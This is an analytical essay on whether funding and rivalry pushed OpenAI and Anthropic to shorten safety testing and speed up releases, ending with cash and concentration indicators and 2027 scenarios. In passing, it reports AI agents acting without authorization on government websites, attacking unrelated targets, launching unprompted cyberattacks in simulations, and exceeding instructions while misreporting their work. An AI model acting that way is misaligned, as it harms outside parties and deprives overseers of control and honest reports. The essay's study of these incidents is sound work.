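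Over longer periods, funding and releases did rise together. OpenAI and Anthropic raised about six times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and their combined rate of new versions rose by about half. This correlation can't show which caused the other. Funding can speed up releases, but popular models also attract investors, and better research methods could increase both. Companies also choose version numbers partly for marketing, and a handful of funding rounds is a very small sample.

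A better test would use a change in funding unrelated to a developer's recent progress. SoftBank's 2026 payments to OpenAI come close, because the companies fixed the dates in advance. But OpenAI could plan its spending around those dates, so its behavior needn't have changed when the money arrived.

### Shorter tests and weaker promises

The most direct evidence of haste is an April 2025 Financial Times report. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 but gave testers only days to evaluate o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved in the testing described it as less thorough and short of resources. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

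The complaints were about the quality of the tests as well as their length. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers may first need to fine-tune it by giving it extra training on the subject. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also sometimes worked on checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development, so their results might not apply to the final version.

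OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain some of the reduction, but not the complaints about resources.

This is moderate evidence that competition shortened testing, because several insiders gave that reason. It is weak evidence about the effect of funding, because none of the published accounts mentions investors, and the first payment from OpenAI's $40 billion round came only that month, probably too late to affect the tests.

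In the same month, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, to let it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI thought a rival's release might change its own decisions, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard.

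Anthropic has weakened its commitments more than once. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to define each level of safety protection before reaching the level below it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024, and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. But the current policy no longer included the detailed warning signs Anthropic had originally promised.

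Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Futurism reports that Kaplan told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that the world would be less safe if one lab stopped while others raced, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay a dangerous model, but only while the company is ahead of its rivals.

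Kaplan's statement is moderate evidence of competitive pressure, because a senior executive publicly gave competition as a reason for changing a safety rule. It also counts against the idea that money alone relieves the pressure, since Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month.

### What departing staff add

OpenAI lost several safety leaders in 2026. Heidecke left in July, as did Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. The company's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

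Staff departures are weak evidence that a company is rushing unless people explain why they left. Gizmodo lists many departures from OpenAI but finds no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, who stayed, gave more useful evidence. He told Wired that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly", which made safety work harder to coordinate. His statement confirms that the pace increased, but he didn't say why.

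TechBriefly (2026) reports that one departing employee complained in a farewell message of a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and promoting the company. It also reports that researchers working on projects other than language models had funding requests refused or reduced. Chen replied that OpenAI was still committed to long-term research, and that using research in real products made the science stronger.

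Those staff were competing for resources during a push to improve ChatGPT. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sent a "code red" memo in response to praise for new models from Google and Anthropic. GPT-5.2 came out that month, 29 days after GPT-5.1. A shortage of cash is unlikely to have prompted the memo, because OpenAI was receiving billions of dollars from SoftBank at the time. Fear of losing users to better products is a more likely explanation.

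### Models held back while money was plentiful

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but limited access to selected organizations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These organizations used it to secure important software. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards.

Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so four months is a long delay. But Anthropic kept selling other models and released Claude 4.7 and 4.8 during that time, so it didn't give up growth altogether. It may also have lacked the computing capacity to offer such a large model to everyone.

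OpenAI held back several models that summer and autumn:

- **July:** OpenAI paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how it built new tests and better monitoring before restoring limited access.
- **August:** OpenAI expanded testing of Astra because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It announced the model about a month later as GPT-6 Astra.
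- **Late September:** OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents acted in unauthorized ways on US government websites. Condon reports that this was its second such halt in three months.
- **28 September:** OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October.

The GPT-6.1 decision is the clearest case because OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready. The model could do more work without human help than earlier models, but it was worse at staying within its instructions and telling users honestly what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and "avoiding laziness" when it runs into obstacles, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026).

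OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misleads its users is a poor product, and another incident could have brought lawsuits or new restrictions. The company did not withdraw GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published test results showing that GPT-6 Astra launched unprompted cyberattacks in simulations much more often than its two predecessors, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

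These cases disprove the claim that well-funded developers always release models as soon as they can. They are only weak evidence that funding made restraint possible, because neither company cited its cash reserves as a reason and both had a more immediate reason to hold back, given what their models could do or had already done. A poorly funded developer that found similar problems and released its model anyway would be a useful comparison, but there is no well-documented case.

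### What the companies' leaders proposed

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should control the pace of AI development. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI, and planned to research how this could work. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", had to set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

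In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI was speeding up its own development and a group of OpenAI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed three steps. Anthropic committed on its own to the first, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The second was for companies in democratic countries to adopt common limits, which might need government help to be legal. The third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argued that an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risks.

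*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how quickly AI can improve itself. Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They wanted limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

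| Proposal | What the company did or promised alone | What it made conditional on others |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Admit embedded evaluators | Limits on the pace of progress, first among democracies and then worldwide |
| Amodei, November | Delay the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks; wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later models; hold back some newer models until it can detect misuse better | A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days; power for regulators to block unsafe models |
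| Altman and Brockman, November | Publish OpenAI's perplexity figures, which measure how well its models predict text | Shared capability limits, and proof of adequate safeguards before passing each one |

OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control over the future. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. This promise concerns a distant decision, so it does little to restrict the models OpenAI sells now. The September pause was more concrete, and OpenAI said it came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI cited this as a reason for common standards, since a company that slows down alone can't tell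 whether its rivals are doing the same.

The OpenAI proposal leaves out much of what would make it enforceable. It doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. It also gives governments no specific role, although OpenAI argued in June that they should have the final say. Amodei's plan relies much more on legislation, which Congress would have to pass.

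Anthropic's own steps are small but measurable. Its six-week delay is about as long as the average gap between its versions in 2026, and the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants Congress to require, and it exempts safety research. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi praises both companies for admitting evaluators but concludes that neither has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

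The delay also shows that Anthropic's position had changed since February, when it dropped its pledge to stop training even if other developers did not. Anthropic had ample money to wait, but it had also been well funded in February, so the summer's security incidents and AI's growing role in research explain the change at least as well as the extra money does.

### Criticism of the timing

Critics point out that Anthropic's calls for restraint coincided with its stock market listing. Amodei published his first essay while the company was preparing to list. Claude 5.2 came out 10 days before the shares began trading, and the second essay appeared 11 days after. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic released its products on time and delayed only a training run that nobody outside the company could see.

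Investors also already knew about the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its prospectus on 26 October. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic described the same decision as a risk before the listing and as leadership on safety afterward. As Tech Trenches accepts, the disclosure also makes it more likely that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

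Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, according to WSOC-TV. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

Talking about danger may not help a company sell shares. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said that misbehaving models raised doubts about whether AI companies could keep growing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. But strict rules could protect established developers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan would let the leading labs write the rules and shut out competitors, Freedom Bunker reports.

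The timing is therefore weak evidence about motives, because either a sincere or a cynical company could have published these essays in the same months. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could provide better evidence by recording the planned start of each training run and the planned date of each release, and publishing the reasons for any missed date.

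## Judging competitive pressure from funding figures

The same funding round can relieve pressure on one company and increase it on a rival, so a judgment about pressure should be about one developer over a stated period. This procedure produces a cautious one:

1. Name the developer and the period, such as OpenAI in 2027.
2. Work out five indicators: how long the developer's cash will last, its fixed obligations relative to revenue, the concentration of funding, the capability gap between the leaders, and the developer's dependence on its next funding event.
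3. Note whether each indicator points to more pressure, less or neither. Don't combine them into a score, because two of them rely on the same cash balance.
4. Write down what you would expect to see if the judgment were wrong.
5. Compare the judgment with testing times and release dates. Without that evidence, keep your confidence low.

### How long the cash lasts

OpenAI's $15 billion of new money in November covers about 1.4 quarters of losses at its latest adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion a quarter. This is less alarming because OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*.

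Operating losses are also a poor guide to how fast cash runs out. OpenAI's operating loss in the first quarter of 2026 was $9.3 billion, but it burned only $3.7 billion in cash. Shares given to staff account for $2.3 billion of the difference. Later in the year, cash burn exceeded the operating loss. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion over the full year, which leaves $41.3 billion for the last three quarters, or an average of $13.8 billion a quarter.

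The March balance also helps show how much of the $122 billion round had arrived by then. OpenAI started the year with $40 billion, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). To reach $73 billion after burning $3.7 billion, it must have taken in about $37 billion, which matches SaaStr's figure. Nvidia had therefore probably paid little or nothing by the end of March.

From there, an analyst can estimate OpenAI's cash at the end of 2026.

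| Billions of dollars | Confirmed payments only | All promised money |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the end of March | 73 | 73 |
| Amazon, April to July | +35 | +35 |
| SoftBank, July and October | +10 | +20 |
| Nvidia | 0 | +30 |
| November round | +11 | +15 |
| Expected cash burn, April to December | −41 | −41 |
| **Cash at the end of December** | **88** | **132** |

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* supports the higher figure. It cites CNBC's report that OpenAI had received about $30 billion from Nvidia and $65 billion from SoftBank, which would mean both had paid in full. But journalists often report promised money as if it had been paid, so the lower figure is still possible.

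OpenAI's cash would last between 2.2 and 3.3 years at the $40 billion a year it plans to burn in 2027. That plan has changed since June, when OpenAI reportedly expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. The two-year total has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so OpenAI seems mostly to be spending the money earlier.

The plan also assumes that revenue will triple. If sales instead stopped growing, OpenAI would take in about $40 billion in 2027 while spending the planned $145 billion, and its cash would last 10 to 15 months. It would probably spend less than planned, because with fewer sales it would need less compute to serve customers. That compute cost 61 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter. If OpenAI saved 61 cents for every dollar that revenue fell short of the plan, its cash would last 16 to 24 months.

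Anthropic does much better on this test. It had roughly $237 billion in cash after its listing. If its sales stayed at the third-quarter pace and it stopped buying short-term compute, it would spend about $53 billion more than it took in during 2027 and about $88 billion more each year after that, so its cash would last about three years.

### Fixed obligations relative to revenue

TechCentral.ie calculated that Anthropic's widely reported $417 billion of commitments equals almost 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. At the third-quarter pace, the same commitments equal only about six years of revenue, because sales grew. The broader total of $900.9 billion that Anthropic disclosed in November equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace.

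"Years of revenue" is a poor measure because some of the contracts run for up to 20 years. Comparing a year's payments with a year's revenue is better.

| Contracts | Average payments per year | Revenue per year | Payments ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, year to September 2027 | $71 billion | $68 billion, the third-quarter pace | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, October 2027 to 2030 | $117 billion | $68 billion, the third-quarter pace | 1.7 |
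| Anthropic, October 2027 to 2030 | $117 billion | $137 billion, Citizens' forecast for 2027 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI, 2026 to 2030 | $133 billion | $40 billion, the third-quarter pace | 3.3 |
| OpenAI, 2026 to 2030 | $133 billion | $168 billion, the average in its own forecast | 0.8 |

The figure for OpenAI's payments comes from an estimate, reported by 龙, that by the end of 2025 the company had committed to buy $665 billion of computing capacity. OpenAI may have added or changed contracts since. It forecasts that its revenue will rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026).

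If the ratio is above 1, the developer's sales must grow to cover its contracts. Both companies need growth, but OpenAI needs much more. That need adds to the pressure to release models early if new models are the main source of growth, as they have been at Anthropic. An analyst should also calculate the ratio without contracts that the developer can easily cancel.

### Concentration of funding

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a standard measure of how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A market with one company scores 10,000, a market with two equal companies scores 5,000, and a market with five equal companies scores 2,000.

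In the first half of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $95 billion and xAI $20 billion. Their shares of the $237 billion total were 51.5%, 40.1% and 8.4%:

51.5² + 40.1² + 8.4² ≈ 4,330

The result depends heavily on what the index measures.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money promised, first half of 2026 | 51% | 40% | 8% | Not counted | Not counted | 4,330 |
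| Money paid, first half of 2026 | 31% | 57% | 12% | Not counted | Not counted | 4,370 |
| Compute used, end of 2025 | 28% | 19% | 10% | 26% | 16% | 2,220 |

The second row gives OpenAI $50.7 billion, which is the $37 billion that arrived by March plus Amazon's $13.7 billion in the second quarter. It assumes investors paid Anthropic and xAI in full. If Nvidia had also paid OpenAI its full $30 billion by June, the index would be about 4,160. OpenAI and Anthropic swap places between the first two rows while the index hardly changes, so you can't tell from the index which company gained an advantage.

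Google and Meta are harder to include. Adding half a year of their estimated compute costs to the other companies' fundraising gives about 3,830. But this compares six months of spending with money the other companies may spend over several years.

Epoch AI's estimates of compute use allow a fairer comparison and give an index of 2,220, close to the score for five equal companies. Even if DeepMind's compute was at the top of Epoch AI's range, the index would be only about 2,450. Funding rounds alone therefore make the frontier look much more like a two-company race than it is.

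### The capability gap between leaders

The capability gap is the time a follower would need to match the leader's current models. Estimating it requires test results rather than financial data. According to Epoch AI, downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by about four months on average, but by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The gap between the top closed models is usually smaller. TechCentral.ie reports that no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long.

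Dividing the length of a delay by the length of a developer's lead gives the share of the lead that the delay would use up. Six more weeks of testing would use up about a third of a four-month lead, a fifth of a six-and-a-half-month lead, or all of a six-week lead.

The lead seemed to pass from OpenAI to Anthropic within weeks in September 2026. The Korea Times carried a Reuters report that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 to counter OpenAI's momentum after GPT-6 Astra. Zvi, who had called Astra impressive, judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. When competitors are this close, a developer has reason to hurry even if it has enough cash to last for years.

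### Dependence on the next funding event

A developer depends on its next funding event if, without that event, it would run out of money during the period in question. If investors provide all the money they have promised, OpenAI's $132 billion would last until the middle of 2029 at its planned rate of cash burn, so it doesn't need another round in 2027 unless its plans go badly wrong.

Dina reported on 2 December that OpenAI was seeking $20 billion in its latest funding round and had given investors more time to join. The company has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار* says OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027, possibly at a valuation below $1.25 trillion.

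A lower valuation would make the listing more expensive but wouldn't necessarily prevent it. To raise $75 billion at a valuation of $900 billion, for example, OpenAI would have to sell 8.3% of itself instead of 6%.

Anthropic depends much less on new investors. *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the company has indicated its November listing was probably its last sale of shares for the foreseeable future. *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (UA.News) reports that Anthropic could still issue notes to Broadcom, which Broadcom could exchange for shares at 85% of the market price if Anthropic missed the notes' revenue conditions. Broadcom would then get about $49 billion of shares for $42 billion of notes.

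### Why a large total isn't proof of haste

OpenAI and Anthropic raised about $337 billion in 2026. They will probably end the year with $325 billion to $369 billion in cash and in money investors have promised but not yet paid, including what they had before this fundraising. The amount they raised is therefore weak evidence of how fast they are working now.

Weak finances don't prove that a company will rush its releases either. In September 2026, OpenAI was losing far more money than Anthropic and trying to raise $30 billion, yet it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Anthropic, which had more cash, released Opus 5.5 the same month. Predictions based on the companies' finances would probably have been wrong in both cases. But two decisions are a small sample, and both companies had other reasons for them.

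For 2027, the indicators suggest that OpenAI is under more financial pressure than Anthropic and both are under pressure from close rivals. There is little reason to be confident that this pressure will affect release dates. The comparison between the two companies would look wrong if OpenAI tested its models for longer before its stock market listing while Anthropic cut its testing short.

Anthropic also made a promise on the day of its listing that outsiders can check. Amodei said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (News, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026). If Anthropic cuts tests short in 2027, a lack of cash probably won't be the reason.

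### Three futures for 2027

If funding keeps growing and OpenAI and Anthropic raise $400 billion in 2027, competitive pressure could fall, because their cash would last longer and they would depend less on the next round. It could rise instead if they used the money to sign larger contracts. For example, if OpenAI's sales stopped growing, $132 billion would cover its planned spending for 15 months. Another $150 billion would extend that to 32 months, but new contracts costing $119 billion a year would bring it back to 15 months.

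Rivals could also respond by raising more money. In June, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios. Shorter safety tests at companies with growing cash balances would suggest that pressure had not fallen, while longer tests, with the money kept in reserve, would suggest that it had not risen.

**Funding falls sharply.** The central forecast of $91 billion is already 73% below the 2026 total, mostly because the companies have so much cash. If they raise less because they need less, the indicators of cash and obligations will hardly change, and competitive pressure should hardly change either. If investors refuse to provide money, the signs should be failed rounds, lower valuations and higher interest rates. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that investors were already beginning to sour on AI stocks in November.

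Even if OpenAI raised only $20 billion in 2027 and its revenue came in 10% below plan, it would end the year with about $101 billion, enough for another 19 months, so it would have time to adjust. Competitive pressure could rise as OpenAI tried to show investors faster growth, or fall if its rivals also had to cut back. If a developer failed to raise money and then delayed a nearly finished model for more testing, that would be evidence against a rise in pressure. A rushed release that insiders blamed on a cash shortage would be evidence against a fall.

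**Funding concentrates in two companies.** A concentration index based on funding could easily give a false alarm. In the central forecast, OpenAI raises $75 billion and Anthropic $16 billion, which puts the index at about 7,100. In the low case, only OpenAI raises money, so the index reaches 10,000 even though Anthropic would still have more than $200 billion. Compute use is a better test. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers left and kept their relative sizes from 2025, the compute index would rise from 2,220 to about 5,180.

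Having fewer rivals might make it easier for the two companies to agree on limits. It might also lead them to watch each other more closely and answer each release with one of their own. If Google or a Chinese developer took the lead, or downloadable models came within a month or two of the best closed ones, the view that concentration had reduced pressure would look wrong. The opposite view would look wrong if both companies kept to a shared testing period while their models were almost equally capable.
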